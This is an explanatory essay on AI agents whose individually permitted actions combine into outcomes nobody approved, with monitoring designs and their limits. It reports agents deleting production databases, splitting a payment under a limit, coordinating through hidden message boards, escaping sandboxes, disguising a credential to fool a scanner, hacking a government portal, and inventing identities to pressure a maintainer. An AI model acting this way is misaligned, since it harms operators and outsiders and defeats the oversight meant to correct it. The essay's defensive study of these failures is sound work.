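# Formal and effective authorisation: when AI agents combine permitted actions into outcomes nobody approved

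## Permissions, approvals and outcomes

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs which people and programs may read, change or use which resources. An administrator records who may do what, and software checks each request against that record before allowing it. The newest kind of user is the AI agent, a language model that acts through tools and chooses its own steps toward a goal someone has set in ordinary words. Each step, such as reading a file or sending a payment, is a tool call, and one agent can make thousands in an hour.

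An access-control system can allow every one of those calls and still let through a result that no responsible person agreed to. This can happen even when the agent holds its permissions legitimately and the checks work, because the problem is the combined effect of the permitted actions.

### How a system decides on one request

Security engineers call anything that can hold permissions a principal, whether it is a person, an organisation, an agent or a service. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) also describes the principal as the unit of accountability, meaning that actions are logged under its name. A principal proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, a secret key or an access token. An access token is a piece of data that one server issues and other services accept for a limited time in place of a password.

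Authentication proves a principal's identity, while authorisation is the decision whether that principal may take a particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, keeps the two apart because they fail differently. A service can establish exactly which agent is calling without establishing that the agent may take the requested action on a given person's behalf.

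Permissions often depend on roles. A company defines a role such as accounts clerk, lists what the role may do, and assigns people or programs to it. Access tokens carry a similar list of scopes, which are short labels such as *files.read* or *email.send*. Scopes come from OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to act for them at another service. Surapani and colleagues point out that *email.send* doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. *files.read* doesn't specify which documents matter, how many times the agent may read them, or whether the permission should lapse when the job is done. Newer extensions let a token carry the details of a specific transaction, but nobody has a settled way to turn "triage these tickets" into a limit that a server can enforce.

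A component called the policy enforcement point intercepts each request, and a policy decision point applies the rules and returns yes or no. If the decision is based only on the current request (who is making it, which action, which object and perhaps what amount), it is a per-action check, which allows or refuses one tool call without regard to what came before or after.

The classical advice on setting permissions is to give every user and program only what it needs for its job. This is least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that it is harder to apply to agents, because every permission in a chain can look innocuous when the chain as a whole does not. A review that checks permissions one at a time will miss such a chain.

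### Sixty payments

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' bills. The agent has permission to add suppliers, edit their bank details, enter invoices, and release payments below $10,000. Larger payments go to a manager.

One afternoon the agent adds a supplier, fills in a bank account that nobody has verified, enters 60 invoices of $9,500 each and releases 60 payments. The payment system allows all 122 tool calls, and $570,000 leaves the company.

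For payment number 37, the software looks up the agent's role, finds the permission to release payments, checks that $9,500 is below the $10,000 limit and allows the payment. It did the same for number 36. It doesn't use the running total or the fact that the same agent created the payee an hour earlier. The limit applies only to each individual payment, so with *n* payments the agent can move just under *n* × $10,000, where *n* depends on how fast the agent works and how much money is in the bank.

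Here one identity holds all four permissions, which a company would normally divide among several human clerks under the rule known as separation of duties.

### What the agent may do, what it can do, and what anyone agreed to

Formal authorisation is the set of permissions that a system records for an identity and checks when that identity makes a request. The accounts-payable agent's permissions take up four lines.

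Effective authorisation is every outcome that an identity can bring about by combining its permissions, whether or not anyone approved that outcome. The list has no obvious end, and includes paying a real supplier on time, paying it twice, diverting its payment to a different account, and sending $570,000 to a stranger.

An approved outcome is one that the responsible person or organisation has agreed to, either explicitly or because it falls within the evident purpose of the task. For example, payment of a monthly electricity bill can count as approved even if nobody signs it off each month.

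*E* is the set of outcomes the agent can reach, and *A* is the set of outcomes somebody approved. The gap that matters here is *E* \ *A*, the outcomes the agent can bring about but nobody approved. An administrator cannot find this gap by inspecting the permissions alone, because permissions and outcomes are different kinds of thing. Finding it requires working out *E* and specifying *A*, which in most offices nobody has ever written down.

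*E* also changes. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that an organisation approved for reading a calendar and that later gains access to email or payments, which extends its reach without any new code. Parisel adds the case of an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve somebody else's access to it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already encountered this problem with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can get at file X by any route, one must check whether he has access, then whether he may change the list of those who have access, then whether he may change who may change that list, and so on.

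The gap can also arise from a single action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service receives only the credential, so it will also deliver mail to Bob. The paper therefore requires that every effect the credentials and enforcement rules allow, once translated into the terms of the approved policy, fall within what that policy permits. This is close to requiring that *E* \ *A* be empty.

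Earlier work also placed approval with a person rather than in the system's records. Saltzer and Schroeder define an unauthorised release or change of information as one "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information", and only then add that it may also break the system's constraints. They warn that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

The vocabulary is not standard. Zhou and Zhang use "authority" for the resources a principal may access and the effects it may produce, and "permission" for one specific allowed operation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "effective authority" for the standing authority that current assurance about an agent justifies, such as placing orders of up to $10,000. That is closer to formal than to effective authorisation. Practitioners have independently arrived at similar wording.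 In a blog post, *Agents Don't Just Do Unauthorized Things*, Nwaneri writes of what an agent "effectively becomes authorized to do", and compares it to a fund whose five strategies each respect their own risk limits but together leave it overexposed to one sector.

### Permission and authority before AI

Computer scientists had drawn most of this distinction long before it could be applied to AI agents. Miller's (2006) doctoral thesis on getting programs to cooperate safely, *Robust Composition*, separates permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do directly to an object, while authority covers the effects it can cause, either directly or through other programs it may interact with.

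His example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file /etc/passwd, where Unix-like systems list their user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file and Bob does not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob sends into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, even though Bob's permissions don't show it. That authority comes partly from how the permissions are arranged and partly from how Alice behaves.

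Miller then compares ways of checking for such routes. Looking up the current permissions is easy but unsafe, because it misses everything indirect. Computing exactly what Bob will eventually be able to affect is intractable, because the answer depends on the behaviour of every program along the way. Assuming the worst of every program and following all the permitted connections never misses a danger, but it also rules out many harmless arrangements. Taking account of how some of the programs are known to behave gives a more precise answer that is still safe. This method loses much of its value when the chain includes a language model, because nobody can specify the model's behaviour in advance, and the designer again has to assume something close to the worst case.

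The distinction also complicates the principle of least privilege. Miller remarks that it is unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. An earlier paper, Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, uses the card game Solitaire to illustrate excess authority. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the desktop systems the paper describes, it could do everything its user could, so it could have searched the user's email and sold the contents without breaking any rules. *Permission and Authority Revisited*, by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

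The coding agent OpenCode, for example, has a Plan mode that restricts ordinary file editing. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) observe in *AuthorityLens* that the agent can still change files in this mode by running commands in the shell.

Miller's analysis does not cover quantity, which matters in the accounts-payable case. His bounds describe whether Bob can affect a given file, not how often. The accounts-payable agent is supposed to be able to pay suppliers, so a list of what it can affect would reveal no problem. Effective authorisation also has to cover how often the agent can use its permissions and in what combinations.

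*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a still older case, in which a program used a valid permission to overwrite a file it should not have touched. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into something a machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Its maintainers gave it permission to write files in that directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file the user named. The customer billing file was in the same directory, and a user who had learned its name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

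Hardy considers the obvious explanations for the failure and finds none of them satisfactory. The code that wrote the output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong when somebody granted the licence for a different purpose. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

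His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

Agents are deputies of this kind much of the time, acting partly on their own credentials and partly on somebody's request. Recent writing mostly uses Hardy's term for attacks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for example, applies it to a compromised agent that outsiders trick into misusing its valid credentials. Capabilities would help with some of those cases but would do very little about the sixty payments, where the agent itself holds every permission it uses.

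### What else it might have been

A company that finds $570,000 missing will first suspect a stolen access token or a bypassed control. If somebody stole the agent's token, authentication has failed. The log names the agent, but an outsider made the calls, and revoking the token stops them. Alternatively, somebody, possibly the agent, may have bypassed the $10,000 limit by tampering with it or by reaching the bank over a connection that the payment system does not cover. In that case at least one action got past a check that should have stopped it.

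Plain error within an approved task is harder to distinguish from an outcome nobody approved. If the agent misreads a decimal point and pays a known supplier $9,500 on a bill for $950, it has done an approved job badly, since the company did approve paying that bill. Better accuracy would fix this. But sixty such errors in a night would also be an outcome nobody approved, and a limit on the total paid would catch them whatever the cause.

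This can happen without an attacker or a malicious agent. Suppose a new supplier sends a genuine bill for $570,000, and a manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday. The agent tries to pay, is refused because the sum is over its limit, and then finds that sixty instalments of $9,500 go through. Judged by the task it was given, the agent has solved the problem competently. But the limit existed so that someone would have to decide on a payment this large, and the manager never decided to send $570,000 to an account that nobody had verified.

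Malice may also be present. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) include an adversary who can influence the agent through the wording of a task or through text planted in a tool's results. But they do not assume a jailbroken agent, meaning one that somebody has manipulated into ignoring its rules, and the adversary does not have to defeat any check. Their test is whether a run in which every action passes can still violate what the user "actually authorized for the episode as a whole". An honest agent can fail that test as easily as a dishonest one, because per-action checks do not take motive as an input.

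## Cases in which agents with valid access did what nobody approved

The accounts-payable agent is hypothetical, but real agents with working credentials have deleted live databases, published results that their users wanted kept inside the company, and tried to trick strangers into running malicious code. In many such incidents, the agent broke through a control or obtained a credential nobody had given it. These cases are ordinary intrusions in which the intruder is an AI agent, though people often cite them as examples of permitted actions adding up to an outcome nobody approved.

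A case belongs in this section only if every step the agent took was within the permissions it held. This rules out cases in which the agent exploited a software flaw, evaded a control or used a credential that nobody had issued to it. A case can still qualify if the agent disobeyed an instruction. When a user types "Leave the live database alone" into a chat, the message is good evidence of what the user approved. But if no software enforces the instruction, it isn't part of the agent's formal authorisation, and an agent that ignores it has stayed within its permissions.

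Of eight incidents from 2025 and 2026 with reasonably detailed public accounts, only two pass cleanly.

### Deleted with permission

Replit sells a coding tool whose agent builds and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application when the agent deleted his live production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to Fortune (2025), a "code and action freeze" was supposed to be in force, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

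According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to production databases during development sessions, with no layer separating the two. The freeze seems to have been an instruction that no technical control enforced, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development from production databases automatically and promising a planning-only mode. Lemkin discovered the loss himself. NDTV (2025) reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he said he would never trust Replit again, and the reply of 20 July, in which Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". Masad also offered a refund and a postmortem.

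The useful evidence is what the agent had access to and what it deleted. Much of the coverage repeated its statement that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, but that statement deserves little weight because a language model's account of its own motives is more generated text. Another of the agent's statements in the same conversation, that Lemkin could not roll the database back, was false. He recovered the data manually.

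Amazon disputes the other clear case, but mostly over who is to blame. In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro deleted and recreated a system. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites employees who said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators. It also describes a second incident, and in both, the engineers could make changes without the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

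Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", a stronger denial than its statement to the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In the rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, address the reported deletion, or say who noticed the problem and how soon.

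Amazon's version is, if anything, more helpful for the test. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and a misconfigured role is formal authorisation wider than anyone intended. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have done the same damage, but the case still belongs in this category because the question is what the permissions allowed, whoever used them.

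Both cases are good evidence that an agent can have permission to do something nobody approved, but weak evidence about combinations of actions. In each case, the agent did the harm by using one destructive permission, and a per-action rule against deleting production systems without sign-off would have stopped it. In the accounts-payable example, by contrast, no single payment looked wrong. The more recent case in the Tom's Hardware report *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, in which the agent had access to the production server, seems to have the same limitation.

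### Notes in a package store

A case inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, matches the accounts-payable example more closely. It did no visible damage at first. OpenAI described it in its technical report on a later and much more serious intrusion.

OpenAI trains and tests agents in isolated environments. It gave the agents shared credentials for an internal store of software packages so they could install software without contacting the public internet directly. On 12 May 2026, an agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it saved a note in the store asking for it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI states that the agents used the credentials they had been given and did not exploit a vulnerability.

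Agents were permitted to save files to the store and to read them. No single note mattered much, but together the notes let agents in separate environments pool what they learned, which OpenAI had neither intended nor approved. By 26 May some agents had used information from the board to help them exploit a flaw in the store and get onto the internet, so from then on the case no longer involves only permitted actions. Its beginnings were not entirely within permission either, because on 8 May an agent had left a file in the store as a by-product of a failed attempt to break out through it.

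An OpenAI team saw some of the message-board activity around 26 May, two weeks after the first request. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board again, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agent activity grew heavy enough to make the store unavailable on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. Even then, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI restricted the store, but on 8 July agents found another way to leave each other messages in it.

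This is one company's reconstruction of its own systems, but it is still the best documented case of several agents' permitted actions combining to produce something that none of the individual permissions described.

### A token in the wrong file, and an open internet connection

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

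ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* follows the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix it on its own initiative. It used an access token to delete a storage volume, assuming this would affect only the test environment. The volume also held the production data, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume.

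Whether the agent had valid access depends on where the token came from. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, which also relays Crane's account, adds that the agent found it in an unrelated file while searching the company's code. If so, the agent did not have valid access, because nobody had issued it that token for this job.

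It fails only narrowly, though, because the agent was working in that code, the token was in it, and Railway's servers treated the token as valid. Permission to read a file that contains a key is, in effect, permission to do whatever the key allows. An administrator who listed the agent's own permissions would have missed this, so an account of effective authorisation has to include the credentials an agent can reach.

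Crane wrote publicly about the deletion the next day. Customers had lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS spent more than 30 hours restoring an older backup and rebuilding recent records from payment emails and calendars. Railway later recovered the deleted data. Most of this account comes from Crane, who had a grievance and had contacted lawyers, but Railway confirmed the central technical point. A deletion requested through its programming interface took effect at once and could not be undone, while the same request on its website had a 48-hour grace period. Deletions requested through the programming interface now have a grace period too.

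A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is harder to classify. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

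In the worst sequence, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

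Much of this was within the permissions AISI had set. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving them. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its isolated environment, a point that Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also makes. But the agent used an anonymity network to get round some restrictions on GitHub, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. AISI could grant access to its own network connection, but not permission to make fake accounts on somebody else's site. An agent on the open internet is subject to the rules of everyone whose systems it uses, so one party may permit an action that another forbids.

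The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the anonymised traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff had shut down every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for watching the exercise in real time. A mistake in the prompt also contributed by leading the agent, in a number of runs, to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended limits. AISI doesn't think this explains everything, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. It remains unsure how far the agents understood that real people were involved.

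### Cases where the agent got past a restriction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, and the model followed the rules. Its isolated environment blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in it and then posted publicly.

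If the connection had been open, this would have been a plain case of an agent ignoring its user, and it would have passed the test. It belongs in a different class because the agent spent an hour defeating the block. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but no one could withdraw the information because other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite the submission.

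In the same post, OpenAI describes the problem of composition, in which "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads somewhere nobody would approve. The incident it uses as an illustration is a poor fit because a check had already blocked one of the steps. The model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions when a scanner detected a credential and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and recorded in its notes that it was working around the scanner.

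Two minor incidents further down the post are better illustrations. In one, the model was looking for a missing resource and logged into the same user's other machines without good reason. It also tried to log into colleagues' machines but failed. In the other, hung processes were blocking the model, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI rated both incidents as low severity. Good examples are scarce, perhaps because companies have very little reason to write about an agent that stays within its permissions and breaks nothing.

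An AI agent clearly exceeded its authorised access in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal. There it exploited a vulnerability that let it give the server instructions without an account. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

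The agent started with valid access of a kind, since anyone may query a public statistics portal. Its next actions were a break-in, even though OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), that its models "took actions we did not intend". The case is relevant to approval only because the research task was legitimate and nobody had asked for an intrusion.

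Discovery was slow. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, after going back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The team emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Crane and Lemkin had noticed their losses quickly because their data was gone, but the Australian portal kept working after the breach.

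The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best known of these incidents and the one that least resembles a combination of permitted actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package store to reach the internet, and collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. With these and further vulnerabilities, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

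Better tracking of what permissions allow in combination might have caught the message board, which dated back to May, but not those exploits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### What companies have not disclosed

The public knows about these incidents because a founder posted in anger, a newspaper had sources, or an organisation decided to publish. Each of these routes leaves incidents out, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much can go unreported when a company decides what to disclose. In May its agents began using DseWiki, a long-dormant German wiki for programmers, as another message board. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there in late August. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to The Next Web, which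 argues that the company publishes general categories of risk but withholds specific incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the omission on 5 September and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

Outside review has also been limited. OpenAI brought in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. In a letter dated 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. He cited an unnamed employee, quoted in Time magazine, who said that related incidents "have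 been happening for a while".

Some disclosures are not detailed enough to classify. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testing partners had seen model activity extend beyond the intended boundaries of their tests. That wording could describe either a bypassed control or an overly broad permission.

The available counts don't show how common such cases are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells a product for guarding against agents, and its count can't be turned into a rate because nobody has published how many agents have write access to production systems or how many actions they take there. AISI's count does give a rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs), but those runs used a hard and sometimes broken hacking task with the filters off, and most of the 19 actions came from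 a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Some kinds of cases probably go unreported more often than others. People notice a missing database within hours, but sixty payments, each under the limit and recorded as allowed, could pass for ordinary business until an auditor added them up. Even then, the company would have no obvious reason to tell anyone. The scarcity of published cases like that is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

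## Why approving each action does not approve the sequence

Per-action checks are more useful than the sixty payments suggest. People can talk a language model into almost anything, but ordinary software outside the model can check every tool call against fixed rules before the call runs. Persuasion doesn't affect those checks, so an attacker who fools the model completely still gets only what the rules allow.

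### What a check before each call can stop

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system of this kind called the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed file, its passport, which lists its capabilities and their limits, such as charging a customer up to $5,000 at a time. The framework that runs the agent holds every tool call until a rule engine has decided on it. The engine refuses the call if the passport is invalid, the capability isn't listed, no policy covers it, or the call breaks a rule, such as a limit on the amount or currency. No language model takes part in the decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. If the engine is unavailable, the call does not run. The median decision took 53 milliseconds.

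This stops many harmful actions. An agent that follows instructions planted in an email still can't pay anyone who isn't on the list of allowed recipients, or send $500 when its limit is $100.

Uchibeke also reports results from a live public contest run by his company, APort, in which people try to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. In the easiest tier, where the policy allowed any merchant and set high limits, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). In the hardest tier, with a $5,000 prize, all 879 attempts failed.

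The comparison supports less than it seems to, because the hardest tier's passport had no capabilities and a $0 limit. The agent could not have paid anybody, so the engine never had to distinguish a proper payment from a fraudulent one. Participants also chose their own tiers. The contest does show that persuading the model is not enough to get a call past the engine, which repeatedly refused calls that people had convinced the model to make. In the easiest tier, though, the engine refused only 5 of the 586 calls that reached it.

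Useful agents fall between those two settings. An accounts-payable agent must be able to pay suppliers, and Uchibeke concedes that many small transfers could together exceed a limit that each one stays under, because the engine evaluates each call independently. His sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000. But the rules, as the paper defines them, compare the current call with the passport's limits and are not allowed to use any outside state, so they have no running total to compare with the cap. A draft of the next version adds a running total.

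Weaknesses that involve several tool calls are easy to find. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's text run as code.

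The count of 302 partly reflects how Wu and colleagues searched. They set out to find chains, and without its chain-finding step their method found only 63 vulnerabilities. They also disguised their test attacks to get past the models' refusals. The count therefore shows what the tools make possible but doesn't measure how often an agent would do it.

### Failures made of permitted steps

Pandey and colleagues formally define this kind of failure. A run is the sequence of actions an agent takes in one task. A compositional authorisation failure is a run, or a group of runs, in which every action passes its own check but the actions together violate a wider policy.

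The agent must satisfy all five parts of the wider policy. Its actions must stay within the user's task (intent). Its disclosures may depend only on information it is entitled to use for the task's purpose (purpose). Its outputs must not derive from untrusted sources in ways the policy forbids (provenance). Its disclosures must stay within what the user consented to, both individually and in total (consent). It may use delegated authority only after checking that the delegation still holds (delegation).

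Together, the sixty payments resemble a breach of consent. Pandey and colleagues define consent in terms of disclosing information, but a spending limit can be breached in the same way, when payments that are each within bounds add up to more than the limit.

They then ask how much a monitor must be able to observe to detect each kind of failure. They divide the five parts into eight kinds and arrange monitors on a ladder from P0 to P7, with an extra rung, P5+, between P5 and P6. Each rung includes everything on the rungs below it.

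| Monitor | What it can observe in addition | Failure it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The current action only | None of the eight |
| P1 | An approximation of the user's intent | Actions outside the task |
| P2 | Labels on data and on the purpose | Disclosure of data labelled as outside the purpose |
| P3 | A record of where data came from | Output that derives from a forbidden source |
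| P4 | The consent that applies to each action | A single disclosure beyond consent |
| P5 | Delegated authority and its current validity | Use of delegated authority without a fresh check |
| P5+ | Running totals for intent and consent | Disclosures that exceed consent only in total |
| P6 | Transfers of data between domains | Labelled data reaching a forbidden output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Other runs with the same purpose | Disclosure that depends on information the purpose doesn't cover |

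Pandey and colleagues built small formal models of agents and, for each rung of the ladder, used a solver to search for runs that broke the policy while passing every check available at that rung. An exhaustive search gave the same results as the solver for all 72 combinations of monitor and failure. This confirms that the solver works on those models, but not that the models resemble a real office. The pattern of one new failure per rung also depends on how the paper divides up the failures and the monitors.

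The paper places six published safeguards on the ladder by reading their designs, without running their code. CaMeL reaches P5 and Fides reaches P6, both by following data as it moves through an agent's work, and none of the six reaches P7. Asking a person to approve each tool call rates P0 because the prompt shows only the current action. This slightly underrates human approval, since people may remember the last action they approved.

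### What a monitor with a memory can enforce

A monitor that remembers earlier actions can handle most of these cases, but there are limits to what it can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a policy, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. It proves that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are, roughly, policies requiring that some definite bad thing never happens.

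A safety property meets three conditions. Whether a run is acceptable depends only on that run. Once a run violates the property, no later step can undo the violation. Every run that violates the property does so after a finite number of steps, so there is a point at which to stop it.

Schneider's example is a rule that lets a program read files and send messages, but not send a message after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state doesn't permit sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. A per-action check that ignores history amounts to a monitor with only one state, so it can't represent the order of actions.

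The accounts-payable agent needs only a slightly larger monitor. If the rule is that no agent may pay a supplier it added itself, the monitor keeps a list of the suppliers each agent has added and blocks that agent's payments to them. This would have stopped the first of the sixty payments. A different monitor could cap the total paid to each supplier at $10,000, which would have allowed the first payment of $9,500 and stopped the second. Neither monitor needs information about what the agent is trying to do.

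Schneider also found that several monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies, so a company can add a rule about new suppliers without rewriting its rule about payment size. Separate monitors therefore combine into a stricter one, even though approvals of separate actions don't combine into approval of the sequence. But a monitor can be too strict, because it can always enforce a harsher rule than its owner wanted, up to the point of allowing nothing. APort's hardest tier comes close to that.

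When an agent does many kinds of work, the main difficulty is knowing which history matters. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of allowed tools would have to include the one that sends money, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Setting limits on the recipient and amount in advance doesn't solve this, because the agent learns the right values only when it reads the transaction history.

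Sapien has a language model write a policy for each request before the agent starts. For the refund, the policy would require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow it to send money only to someone listed as a sender in the past week, and only for the amount listed. The model that writes the policy reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who plants text in an email can't influence the rules. Ordinary software applies most of the rules, but a language model answers narrow questions that code can't, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

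Tiffany and colleagues evaluated this by assuming that an attacker had full control of the agent, then checking whether the policy left any route to the attacker's goal. It left none for 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests in which attackers plant instructions in material an agent reads. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, it left none for 62–85%, about twice the share that lists of allowed tools achieved. The agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them. Memory therefore helps a great deal, but 15–38% of the attacks on the longer tasks still had a route to the attacker's goal. A vague request also produces a loose policy, and Sapien does not try to second-guess the user.

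Other projects take a similar approach with rules specified in advance. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds each proposed call to the record of the run so far and checks whether the extended record would still obey the rules, such as a rule that the agent must log in before doing anything else. *VIGIL* (2026) uses rules in the familiar access-control form but applies them to a whole run.

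A rule about a sequence of actions works only if the record contains the history the rule needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor whose rules required approval before any risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The monitor flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks built from chains of calls that look harmless individually. It also flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks against agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it wrongly flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

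The false alarms occurred because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment. In the banking tests, the monitor caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, which would make it useless as an automatic block. The monitor can also miss an attack that includes a recorded approval. It missed one STAC attack because a confirmation step before the harmful deletion satisfied the rule.

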